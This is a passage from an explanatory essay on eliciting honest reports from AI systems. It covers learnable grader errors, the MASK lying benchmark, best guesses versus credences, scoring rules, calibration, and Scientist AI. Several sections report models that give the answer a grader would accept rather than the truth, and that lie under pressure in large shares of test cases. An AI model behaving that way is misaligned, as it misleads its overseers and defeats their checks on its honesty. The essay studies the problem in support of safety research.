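Predictable mistakes are different because an agent can learn to copy them. If the reviewers' camera stands at an angle that makes players on the far side look offside when they are level, a clever referee will learn this and call those players offside. Friedl and colleagues call a grader's mistakes "learnable" when, for some question in training, the most likely truth differs from the grader's most likely verdict, given what the agent observes. They prove that every agent that is fully capable at earning the training reward will then be an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the grader would accept. Greater capability makes this problem worse, because a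 less capable referee might never notice the pattern in the reviewers' mistakes.

Their other result is that even error-free grading in training cannot guarantee an honest agent. If the grader is always right during training, saying what is true and agreeing with the grader require the same behaviour, so an agent earns the same rewards whichever goal it has learned. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. Even if all the labels are right, the trained model may have learned to predict what the engineer would say. The difference shows only when someone gives it code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

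This theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't cover methods that favour honest agents for some reason other than their performance, perhaps because of how they treat the agents' internal workings. The experiments with quirky models suggest that some methods do have useful biases, since most probes trained on Alice's prompts also tracked the truth in Bob's, although nothing in their training data required it.

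All these results rest on simplifying assumptions. The most important is that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment. Questions then refer to variables the agent already uses, so the reporter has nothing to translate, which removes much of the original difficulty. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model of the world.

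They also assume that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes, that the grader reasons from a correct model, and that each question is unambiguously about the value of one variable. The theorems about capable agents also require that an answer affect the reward only through its grading. For example, a vault owner who hears "the diamond is gone" may send a guard, which may change what happens next. A reporter whose reward depends on that outcome would have other reasons for choosing its words.

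### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

If belief is the target, a test should compare a model's statements with its beliefs and not only with the facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *The MASK Benchmark* with 1,500 examples, each built around a claim known to be true or false, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. For each claim they wrote a "pressure prompt", a situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as a request to draft a misleading press release.

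The MASK benchmark identifies a model's belief by asking about the claim neutrally. The model gets the same direct question three times. For yes-or-no claims, it also gets two related questions, whose answers should be consistent with its answer to the direct question. If the answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief on the matter. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to. A statement the model makes under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and a belief counts as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts.

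The two measures can give opposite results for the same answer. The poverty rate was 11.4 percent. A model that believes it was below 5 percent, and says so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. If the model instead says under pressure that the rate was above 5 percent, its answer is true, but the benchmark counts it as a lie. A truthfulness standard would accept that answer.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. None of the leading models they report on was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of examples. In the remaining examples, the model either evaded the question or had no belief about the answer. But the more capable models held accurate beliefs in over 70 percent of examples. Tests that used only neutral factual questions would have missed this dishonesty.

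Two checks support the method. On 150 examples, hand-assigned labels agreed with the automatic result 86.4 percent of the time. The researchers also sent GPT-4o a follow-up prompt that removed the pressure and asked whether its answer had been truthful. Its replies matched the benchmark's result in 83.6 percent of the cases where that result was clearly "honest" or "lie".

MASK usually infers a model's belief from its answers to neutral questions. A human simulator that answers that the diamond is safe, both when asked neutrally and under pressure, would therefore be scored as honest. The benchmark can catch a model that changes its answer to serve some purpose, but not one that gives everyone the same false answer. In about a quarter of the examples, the researchers don't elicit a belief at all, because the prompt supplies the relevant fact and they assume that the model accepts it.

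Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training, with a rank correlation of 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1. Honesty fell, with a correlation of −0.60. Part of that fall may come from the scoring. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie, so examples where it has no consistent belief count as honest, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. If two models each contradict 40 percent of their consistent beliefs, but one has such beliefs in half of the examples and the other in 90 percent, their lie rates will be 20 and 36 percent, and the second will look less honest. In their announcement of the benchmark, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers report slightly weaker correlations for other versions of the score. They are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale,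 but not that it declines.

Some later models score higher. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, the highest honesty score is about 96 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95 percent when it reasons before answering, while Llama 4 Maverick scores about 50 percent. Scale Labs warns that evasive answers and missing beliefs, which make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses, raise the score. A model that scores 95 percent may therefore be explicitly honest in only 60 to 70 percent of examples, which is still well above the 46 percent in the original study.

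Reasoning before answering does not by itself explain the improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 72 to 82 percent when it reasoned first, but o3-mini stayed between 47 and 50 percent whether it reasoned a little or a lot. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a 2026 project preview, reports on seven newer models and finds that accuracy still rises with computation. Most of the seven are about as honest as the old trend predicts, or less honest. Two are much more honest than it predicts and are also at or near the top for accuracy.

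## Reporting a single best guess

MASK assigns no belief to a model whose answers are inconsistent. Under the best-guess definition of honesty that Friedl and colleagues use, a model choosing from a list of answers can always answer honestly by giving the one it considers most probable, even if that probability is low. If two answers tie for most probable, either is honest.

### Four ways to take a question

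Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.45 that the diamond is in the vault, 0.35 that it is in a robber's pack and 0.20 that it is abroad. The owner asks where it is. The four readings that Friedl and colleagues distinguish lead to different answers:

- If the owner wants to know whether there is a place where the predictor believes the diamond to be, the answer is probably "no", since 0.45 is a long way from being sure.
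- If the owner wants credences, the answer is the three numbers.
- If the owner wants an expected value, the question has to be about something one can average, such as distance. If the three places are 0, 10 and 1,000 kilometres from the pedestal, the expected distance is 203.5 kilometres, although the predictor is certain that the diamond is not at that distance.
- If the owner wants a best guess, the answer is "in the vault".

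Friedl and colleagues adopt the last reading partly because they find honest assertion of facts conceptually clearer than honest reporting of credences. They also choose it because it is closer to the plain assertions language models make in conversation.

Neither reason settles the matter. An agent has a most likely answer only if it has credences, so the definition can't be much clearer than the idea of a credence. Its real advantage is that a single answer is easy to mark right or wrong. In conversation, people who hear "The diamond is in the vault" usually assume the speaker is more than 45 percent confident. A reporter could begin with "My best guess is", but the owner still wouldn't know whether the probability was 45 or 99 percent.

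### Which rewards favour the best guess

The reward that encouraged the football referees to be honest, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, also works with any finite number of options. The expected reward for each answer is still its probability, which is 0.45 for "in the vault" and 0.35 and 0.20 for the other two. The agent therefore does best by choosing the mode, the most probable answer.

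Other rewards don't have this property. Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proves that, as long as a wrong answer never costs less than a correct one, only the 0–1 scheme always favours the most likely answer. (Changes that don't affect the choice, such as doubling every reward, don't count as different schemes.)

An owner could easily have good reason to depart from the 0–1 scheme. Missing a theft is worse than raising a false alarm, so the owner might deduct 9 points for a false "there" and 1 point for a false "gone". If the reporter's credence that the diamond is there is q, its expected loss is 9(1 − q) points for saying "there" and q points for saying "gone", so it should say "there" only if q is above 0.9. A reporter with a credence of 0.8 would learn to say "gone", even though its best guess is that the diamond is there.

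Partial credit has a similar effect. Suppose the owner gives three quarters of a point for confusing "in a robber's pack" with "abroad", since both mean that someone has stolen the diamond. Then the average score for "in a robber's pack" is 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.50, which is higher than the average for "in the vault".

Gneiting cites textbook writers who find it hard to think of an application where all errors are equally serious, and suggests that practitioners might do better to work with probabilities. For a vault owner who wants best guesses, the lesson is to leave how serious errors are out of the training reward and consider it only when deciding what to do. But the owner needs probabilities to make that decision, and a best guess doesn't include them.

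Even the right reward scheme determines the best answer to give only while someone is giving out rewards. Friedl and colleagues compare ELK with a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer gives it to the winner. The vault owner wants honest answers to questions asked after training, when there is no reward.

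### Quantities on a continuous scale

Friedl and colleagues also remark that no scoring rule exists for eliciting the mode. This seems to contradict the success of the 0–1 reward, but the theorem they cite does not apply to the discrete variables in their formal model. The theorem, from Heinrich's *The mode functional is not elicitable* (2014), concerns a real-valued quantity with a probability density, such as the diamond's exact distance from the door. Any single exact value of such a quantity has probability zero, so a reward for exact hits is useless because every answer has an expected reward of zero.

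Changing the reward to accept near misses can favour an answer far from the mode. Suppose the diamond is somewhere along a corridor. The predictor spreads a probability of 0.99 evenly over a two-metre stretch by the door and gives the remaining 0.01 to a crack one millimetre wide at the far end. The density is 0.495 per metre by the door and 10 per metre in the crack, so the mode is in the crack. If the reporter earns 1 for any answer within half a metre of the truth, its expected reward is 0.495 for naming the middle of the stretch by the door and 0.01 for naming the crack.

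A smaller tolerance would solve this case. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a text on Bayesian statistics, notes that the best answer approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks to zero. But for any fixed tolerance, some other density has a peak so narrow that the best answer misses it. The owner also may not want the mode here, since the predictor is 99 percent sure the diamond is by the door.

Heinrich's proof relied on narrow peaks like this one. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, question how much such peaks matter in practice, since most applications can assume a smoother distribution. They then prove that the mode still can't be elicited when the density is continuous and has only one peak.

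Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler start with a density that is almost flat over an interval, with a slight peak at a point A. A scoring rule that elicits the mode must give A a better expected score than another point B. If the peak is at B instead, B must have the better score. As both peaks flatten out, the two densities approach the same flat one, so A and B must have equal average scores over the interval. The same reasoning applies to every interval that contains both points. They show that a rule can meet all these conditions only if its score does not depend on the answer, and such a rule can't elicit the mode.

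In practice the owner can ask for the distance rounded to the nearest metre, which leaves finitely many answers, so the 0–1 reward works again. But the best guess may depend on the rounding. Here it moves from by the door to in the crack when the owner asks for the nearest millimetre instead of the nearest metre.

### How the question divides the possibilities

The same difficulty arises with ordinary questions. When the owner asks "Where is the diamond?", the best guess is "in the vault", because the vault has a probability of 0.45 and the other two places have 0.35 and 0.20. When the owner asks "Is the diamond in the vault?", the best guess is "no", because the other two places have a combined probability of 0.55. Both answers are honest. Friedl and colleagues' definition involves no contradiction, because they treat each question as naming one variable, and the diamond's location is a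 different variable from whether it is in the vault, but the owner still has to decide whether to call the police.

Dividing the alternatives more finely widens the gap. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.02 to the diamond being in the vault and 0.01 to each of 98 hiding places elsewhere. An honest reporter would still answer that the diamond is in the vault, although the predictor gives a probability of 0.98 to its having been stolen. This could matter a good deal for ELK, because there may be few ways for the vault to work as intended and very many ways to tamper with it. An honest reporter could answer "nothing unusual" when asked what happened, even if the predictor gave tampering a probability close to 1.

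A designer faces the same choice when building the reporter. The predictor's view is a list of possible worlds with probabilities. One reporter might answer every question from the single most likely world. Another might take each question separately and add up the probabilities of the worlds that fit each answer. *The Bayesian Way* points out that these methods can give different answers, because the most likely combination of values may not include the most likely value of each variable.

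For instance, let the predictor consider four possibilities:

| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera is working | 0.40 |
| A thief left a fake on the pedestal | 0.25 |
| A thief hacked the camera | 0.20 |
| A thief taped a photograph over the lens | 0.15 |

The first reporter answers that the diamond is there. The second answers that it is gone, because the probabilities of the three thefts add up to 0.60. Friedl and colleagues' definition requires the second answer, and the translator in Christiano and colleagues' Game of Life example also adds up the probabilities of worlds. The one advantage of the first method is that answers taken from a single world can never contradict each other.

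Yes-or-no questions reduce this problem, since the answer at least tells the owner whether the probability is above or below one half, but they don't remove it. With the original figures, the reporter will answer no when asked separately whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or abroad, although the predictor's probabilities for the three add up to 1.

### A hundred reassuring answers

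The problem gets worse with the number of questions. Take the camera software with a hundred weaknesses again, and suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.02 that a robber exploited any particular one, independently of the others. The owner asks about each in turn, and each time the reporter's best guess is that the robber did not exploit it. Each answer has a 98 percent chance of being right. But the chance that the robber exploited at least one weakness is

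1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An owner who concludes from the hundred answers that nobody tampered with the camera will probably be wrong. Even the first thirty-five denials are more likely than not to include an error.

The answers also don't show how the risks are related. If robbers always exploited either all of the weaknesses or none, the reporter would give the same hundred answers, but the chance of tampering would be only 2 percent. The owner can't tell from the answers alone whether the risk is 2 percent or 87 percent.

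Philosophers have studied two puzzles with this structure. Henry Kyburg presented the first, the lottery paradox, in 1959 (Makinson 2012, *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*). In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, ticket 1 has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If high probability is ever enough to accept a claim, it is enough here, so we should accept that ticket 1 will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If we may also join any two accepted claims with "and", we end up accepting that every ticket will lose, although we know that one will win.

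Kyburg blamed the rule for joining claims, and called the habit of insisting on it "conjunctivitis".

The second puzzle comes from *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965). A writer believes each statement in their new book. Because their earlier books needed corrections, they also believe that this one contains at least one mistake, and say so in the preface. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. Makinson tentatively proposed that each belief can be rational even when the whole set is not. He accepted the unwelcome consequence that the writer would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set.

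The hundred weaknesses are more like the preface paradox than the lottery paradox, because the risks are independent and an error is likely but not certain. If the owner asks "Did the robber exploit any of them?", the reporter will answer "yes", but it will still answer "no" about each one individually. All 101 answers are honest best guesses, but they can't all be true.

### Belief as a high enough credence

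Both puzzles arise from the idea that believing a claim is a matter of having enough confidence in it. The philosopher Richard Foley called one version the Lockean thesis, after remarks by John Locke. It holds that it is rational to believe a claim exactly when it is rational to have a sufficiently high credence in it (Silva 2024, *The Lockean Thesis*). Philosophers disagree about the threshold but usually place it between 0.5 and 1. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, use variants of both puzzles to work out how belief and credence should be related.

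For a yes-or-no question, a best guess is much like a Lockean belief with the threshold at one half. With more options, a best guess can have a probability below one half. The predictor's best guess is that the diamond is in the vault, but its probability is only 0.45, so no Lockean would call it a belief. A threshold of 0.5 or more also prevents the reporter from affirming a claim and denying something that follows from it, because a claim is never more probable than its consequences. A reporter of best guesses can contradict itself in this way. Here it will say that the diamond is in the vault, which implies that it wasn't stolen, and also that someone probably stole it.

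Raising the threshold doesn't get rid of the lottery paradox, because a large enough lottery will produce it for any threshold below 1. With a threshold of 0.99, any lottery of more than a hundred tickets is large enough. A threshold of exactly 1 would work, but Kyburg objected that we would then have almost no beliefs about the world. Another difficulty, which Silva describes, is that many philosophers think odds alone never justify believing outright that a ticket will lose. That objection is less troubling for a best guess, because people don't expect a guess to have such firm support.

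*Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Igor Douven, traces the lottery paradox to the combination of the Lockean thesis, the rule for joining beliefs, and a ban on believing explicit contradictions. Few people want to give up the ban, so most replies change one of the other two principles.

### Stable beliefs

Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep all three principles by being stricter about which credences amount to beliefs. In the simplest version of his theory, an agent finds the strongest claim whose probability would stay above one half if the agent learned anything compatible with it. The agent then believes that claim and everything that follows from it. If there are finitely many possibilities and a claim is not certain, its probability is this stable exactly when each possibility it leaves open is more probable than all the excluded possibilities put together.

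"The diamond is in the vault" fails the test, because its probability of 0.45 is less than the 0.55 it excludes. "The diamond is in the vault or in a robber's pack" passes, because the two locations have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, each more than the 0.20 the claim excludes. The reporter would therefore say only that the diamond is not abroad. Its beliefs can't conflict, because they all follow from that one claim.

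This test can leave the reporter able to say very little. For the hundred independent weaknesses, the strongest claim that passes is that the robber did not exploit all hundred of them. Any stronger claim would rule out possibilities that are together more probable than one it leaves open. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, and the reporter's owner would probably agree.

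Stable beliefs also depend on how we divide the possibilities. If we split "in a robber's pack" into a left pocket and a right pocket, each with probability 0.175, the reporter can no longer rule out anything, because 0.175 is less than the 0.20 for "abroad". Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on context in this way. When the only question is whether the robber exploited weakness 7, the reporter may believe that he did not, since 0.98 is more than 0.02. The reporter will never contradict itself within one context, but an owner who combines its answers from a hundred such contexts runs an 87 percent risk of error.

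### Asking the compound question

A simpler remedy is to follow Kyburg in giving up the rule for joining beliefs, and have the owner ask directly about whatever matters. The predictor has probabilities for combinations of events as well as for single events, so the reporter can answer "yes" when asked whether the robber exploited any weakness. The owner can reject the plan on that basis, even if the reporter also answers "no" about each particular weakness.

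This works well when the owner knows which compound question to ask. But a hundred weaknesses allow about 10³⁰ combinations, and people can hardly avoid drawing conclusions by combining answers to questions they asked months apart and never thought of as connected.

Makinson proposes keeping the rule as a "lossy" one, to be used with restraint and with error bounds that people can calculate. The most familiar bound is the sum of the risks. If each of ten answers has at most a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 20 percent, whether or not the risks are independent. But the owner can calculate this only with a limit on the risk for each answer. From a best-guess reporter's bare "no", the owner can infer only that the risk of error is at most one half, which makes the bound useless for two or more answers because the sum reaches 100 percent.

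## Reporting degrees of belief

If the reporter gave a credence with each answer, the owner would know how large each risk is and could add them up, as Makinson suggests. This also avoids the lottery paradox, because a reporter can assign each ticket a high probability of losing and still assign zero probability to all of them losing together.

### Adding up worlds and sampling them

Two appendices by Christiano and colleagues show where such numbers could come from. One is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules based on how many of their neighbours are alive. The humans in this universe see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The predictor has learned the real rules, and it assigns a probability to each history of the whole grid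 that fits the counts.

Every question in this example is about the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The intended translator looks up the object's pattern of cells, then adds the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears at that place and time. If three histories remain, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the object appears there only in the two less likely ones, the answer is 0.4. The human simulator instead gives the probability that a human would reach from the counts.

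A realistic predictor can't list every possible world, so the other appendix describes a network that represents what may have happened as a string of numbers, z. Given the footage and the planned actions, the network can draw many values of z, each describing one possible world. The reporter receives a single z and answers only about that world, for example "The diamond is gone". We can estimate the predictor's probabilities by repeating the draw. If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.3 to the diamond being there, the reporter will answer "The diamond is there" in about 30 draws out of 100.

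Such estimates are rough for rare events. A theft with a probability of 0.001 has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws. But the draws make it easier to combine answers, because all the answers about one draw describe the same world. An owner who has kept the draws can estimate the chance that a robber exploited any of the hundred weaknesses by counting the draws with at least one exploited weakness, even if they only think of the question months later.

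Christiano and colleagues use sampling because their lenient scoring rule doesn't determine whether "10 percent" was a worse answer than "90 percent" when the diamond stayed in the room. A definite answer about one sampled world is easier to grade, because a human can mark "gone" as wrong.

However, grading flat answers can discourage accurate translation when the predictor is unsure. Suppose the diamond is there in 30 percent of videos of a certain kind, and the predictor correctly gives it a probability of 0.3 in each. The sampled world then contains the diamond in 30 percent of draws, whether or not the real vault does. A reporter that translates the sampled world will match reality in 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 percent of cases. One that recognises this kind of video and always answers "gone" will match it in 70 percent. Training on true labels would therefore favour the second reporter,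 which would answer "gone" on all of a hundred draws and so give only the best guess, without its probability. This matters less if the predictor is nearly certain in the training cases.

### Scoring a stated probability

Another approach is to have the reporter state a probability and to grade the number itself. Glenn Brier published the best-known method in 1950, for weather forecasts. The Brier score counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the penalty is the squared difference between that value and the forecast. If the diamond is there, a reporter that gave this a probability of 10 percent gets a penalty of 0.81, and one that gave it 90 percent gets 0.01.

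The 10 percent answer therefore does worse on this occasion, but a reporter whose credence really is 0.1 still has no reason to say anything else. Let q be its credence that the diamond is there and r the number it reports. The penalty it expects is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected penalty is smallest when r equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if the forecaster's own credence is always the only report that minimizes the expected penalty.

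Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty is the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the expected penalty is

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + r(1 − 2q)

This is a straight line in r, so the best report is 0 if the reporter's credence is below one half and 1 if it is above. The table shows the expected penalties for a reporter with a credence of 0.3.

| Report | Brier score | Plain difference |
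|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If a report is scored by the plain difference between it and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), an honest report of 0.3 does worse on average than a report of 0. The owner then gets a best guess about whether the claim is true, written as a number, rather than a degree of belief.

Proper rules also differ in how strongly they discourage particular errors. If the reporter's credence in a theft is 0.01 and it reports 0.0001, the Brier score adds only about 0.0001 to its expected penalty. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it adds about 0.036 for the same misreport. An owner who worries about rare but ruinous thefts may prefer the logarithmic score.

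### From a number to a decision

Suppose a theft would cost the owner 100, and an inspection that costs 10 would prevent it. The predictor gives a probability of 0.2 to a theft tonight. An owner who hears only the best guess, "no theft", skips the inspection and has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. An owner who hears the credence pays 10 for the inspection. The inspection is worthwhile whenever the probability of theft is above 0.1, but the best guess changes only at 0.5.

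Suppose that over 100 nights the predictor gives theft a probability of 0.2 on 20 nights and 0.02 on the other 80. The best guess is "no theft" every night, so an owner who is told only the best guess can't tell which nights are riskier. Never inspecting has an expected cost of 20 × 20 + 80 × 2 = 560, and inspecting every night, which requires no reporter, costs 1,000. An owner who is told the credences can inspect on only the 20 riskier nights, for an expected cost of 200 + 160 = 360.

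A neighbour whose inspections cost 30 can reasonably stay at home given the same probability of 0.2. The reporter doesn't need to know either owner's costs. But these savings depend on the probabilities being accurate, and a reporter can't ensure that by faithfully passing on a predictor's credences.

### The model's own credence or a corrected one

Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.9 to its answers on questions that it gets right 60 percent of the time. A faithful report of its credence is 0.9, while a calibrated report is 0.6. Researchers use the word "honesty" for both. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a paper on training models to express confidence, evaluates honesty by whether a model's confidence matches its ability, which researchers usually measure by the correctness of its answers. By that standard, the honest report is 0.6, but it is 0.9 if honesty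 means reporting what the model believes.

The vault owner has good reason to want the calibrated number. If the reporter gives a 95 percent chance that the diamond is safe, the owner won't inspect. If the diamond is safe on only 80 percent of such nights, skipping the inspection has an expected cost of 20, while inspecting would have cost 10.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, argue that a model should report its own degree of belief. They think that its main training should make its beliefs accurate, and that a separate step should teach it to report them faithfully. In their view, calibration ties a model's reports to its error rate over a dataset instead of its uncertainty about the particular answer. Training for calibration also teaches the model new things about the task, and may discard what it originally believed.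 They concede that a model that reports its beliefs faithfully can still be confidently wrong and mislead people.

Calibration is also difficult because someone must know which answers were correct before they can replace 0.9 with 0.6, and nobody knows this for hidden tampering. The owner could work out a correction from ordinary burglaries and apply it to tampering, but only by assuming that the model is equally overconfident about both. If the model is right about burglars 60 percent of the time when it gives a probability of 0.9, it might be right about its own camera 20 percent or 99 percent of the time when it gives the same probability.

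Stated confidence is easier to check in forecasting because the outcomes eventually become known. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a language model trained to forecast world events. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70 percent of the time, and at 0.75 it was right only 44 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a probe to predict from the model's internal activations whether a forecast would prove correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which differed from the training questions, the probe's gap more than tripled to 0.140 but was still smaller than the model's, which was 0.178.

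Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the probe recovers a well-calibrated confidence that the model distorts when putting it into words. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the probe has learned to correct for the model's overconfidence. On the main test, the probe and the stated confidence were almost equally good at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones (AUROC of about 0.76 for both), so the probe's better calibration could come mostly from rescaling the numbers. For two other models, the probes ranked forecasts better than the stated confidence did (0.77 against 0.67 and 0.78 against 0.69), which suggests that the activations held useful information missing from the stated confidence. But a probe trained on actual outcomes learns to predict outcomes, so its output may not be the model's own credence.

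The Brier score has the same ambiguity. If a model's credence is 0.9, reporting 0.9 gives the lowest expected penalty according to that credence. But a separate reporter trained on true labels can again learn to correct the predictor. If only 60% of the claims given a credence of 0.9 are true, reporting 0.9 gives an average penalty of (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.24 = 0.33, while reporting 0.6 gives only 0.24.

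For ELK, it seems better to have the reporter give the faithful number and leave any correction to a later step. An owner with good records can correct 0.9 to 0.6 without the reporter's help. But if the reporter has replaced several different credences with the same 0.6, the owner can't tell which answers the model was surest of. And without records, the faithful number is the only one available.

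### Teaching models to express their own confidence

Eikema and colleagues show that a model can be trained to report its confidence faithfully without being given correct answers. They asked a model each question ten times and took its confidence in each answer to be the share of the other answers that did not contradict it. They then added a matching phrase to each answer, such as "likely" for a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70, and trained the model on the results. Before training, one model answered without hedging that Bruce Beresford directed the film *Two of Us*. Afterwards, it answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. This is an odd way to answer a question, but it tells the reader that the name is a weak guess.

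A faithfulness score of 1 means that the wording matches the model's confidence perfectly, and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. Three models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training. Asking them to express uncertainty raised this to between 0.55 and 0.59, and training them with the phrases placed within the answers raised it to between 0.71 and 0.79. One model scored 0.78 with words, and a version of it that predicted a number scored 0.81. That model became much better at showing how unsure it was, though its accuracy on the main set of questions fell slightly when it learned to use the phrases, from 23.6 to 21.9 percent.

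Models without such training are less reliable, even if we interpret each one's phrases by how it uses them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how confident each of 13 models was, on average, when it used a phrase like "I think", again by comparing repeated answers. They then used these averages to predict each model's confidence in new sentences. The predictions were worse for every model when the questions came from a different dataset. For GPT-5, the typical error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. An owner who had learned what "probably" meant in GPT-5's answers about films couldn't safely assume that it meant the same in answers about cameras.

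Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can sound more cautious without being less confident. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of Qwen2.5-7B with one that had also learned from another model's reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of the model's language was 0.96 for the first and 0.58 for the second, while an estimate of confidence based on the model's internal states was about 0.92 for both. *MetaFaith* (2025) offers prompts that encourage models to express their confidence faithfully, but when Gani and colleagues adapted such prompts to reasoning models, accuracy improved but faithfulness hardly changed.

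Their results also show that a model's language can roughly match its internal confidence on average while both are far too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, a small DeepSeek model got only 6 percent right, yet the decisiveness of its reasoning averaged 0.68 and three estimates of its internal confidence ranged from 0.65 to 0.73. The comparison with accuracy is loose, because the decisiveness and confidence figures describe steps of reasoning and the 6 percent describes final answers. The three estimates often disagreed about individual chains of thought, so it isn't obvious which of them a faithful report should match.

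### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most developed programme with probabilities as its target. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a safer alternative to AI agents. They want a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own, partly by training it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory of the system's central part, the Predictor.

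Bengio and colleagues' Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a starting distribution, or prior, on all the training data. They call the Predictor honest if it is calibrated and its answers don't depend on the effects they would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if there is too little data or the prior is bad.

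The Scientist AI's target is the posterior probability, which differs from both the model's own credence and how often such events occur. Suppose the posterior probability of a theft is 0.3, but a network with limited computing power arrives at 0.2, and thefts occur in 40 percent of such cases. A faithful report of the network's credence is 0.2, the Scientist AI's target is 0.3, and a correction based on past results would give 0.4. More computation should move the network from 0.2 towards 0.3, but moving the target towards 0.4 would take more data or a better prior.

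The Predictor's designers want to separate facts from reports of what someone said, so that it doesn't merely imitate people. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data record that the company said so, and whether the product is safe is a separate question for the Predictor. Similarly, the vault owner could ask whether the diamond is there, and separately whether a guard would say it is.

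On most subjects, however, the data contain only what people said. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a component that proposes explanations for each recorded claim, which must always include the possibility that the claim is true. The Predictor must give that possibility a probability, and training favours probabilities that help explain the records. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour facts over imitation because a single fact can explain what many different people say.

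As with ELK's two reporters, the statement "the diamond is there" could come to mean either that the diamond is there or that people with the usual evidence would say it is. Bengio and colleagues treat the idea that the factual meaning will carry over to new subjects as a claim to test, not a proven result. They also acknowledge that their design only partly solves ELK, because the network may represent things that it never expresses as statements. Friedl and colleagues, one of whom co-authored Bengio's 2026 paper, say that their own results apply to Scientist AI as well. If so, its training would need some way to favor an honest Predictor over one that does equally well in training by imitating its evaluators.

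The design also uses probabilities to decide which answers to release. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm. It measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing an answer would raise the risk of a theft from 2 to 20 percent, the log-odds would rise by about 2.5, and a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. A best guess would be useless here because it would be "no theft" at both 2 and 20 percent.

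The guardrail works only if the Predictor doesn't systematically understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others, and the second is the most that training can multiply that share by. If the share is one in a million and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in 1,000. They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards those errors. The theorem doesn't establish how small they are. It also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as when a Predictor gives a theft a probability of 0.01 because its data didn't include the trick the thief used.

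### What can go wrong with a number

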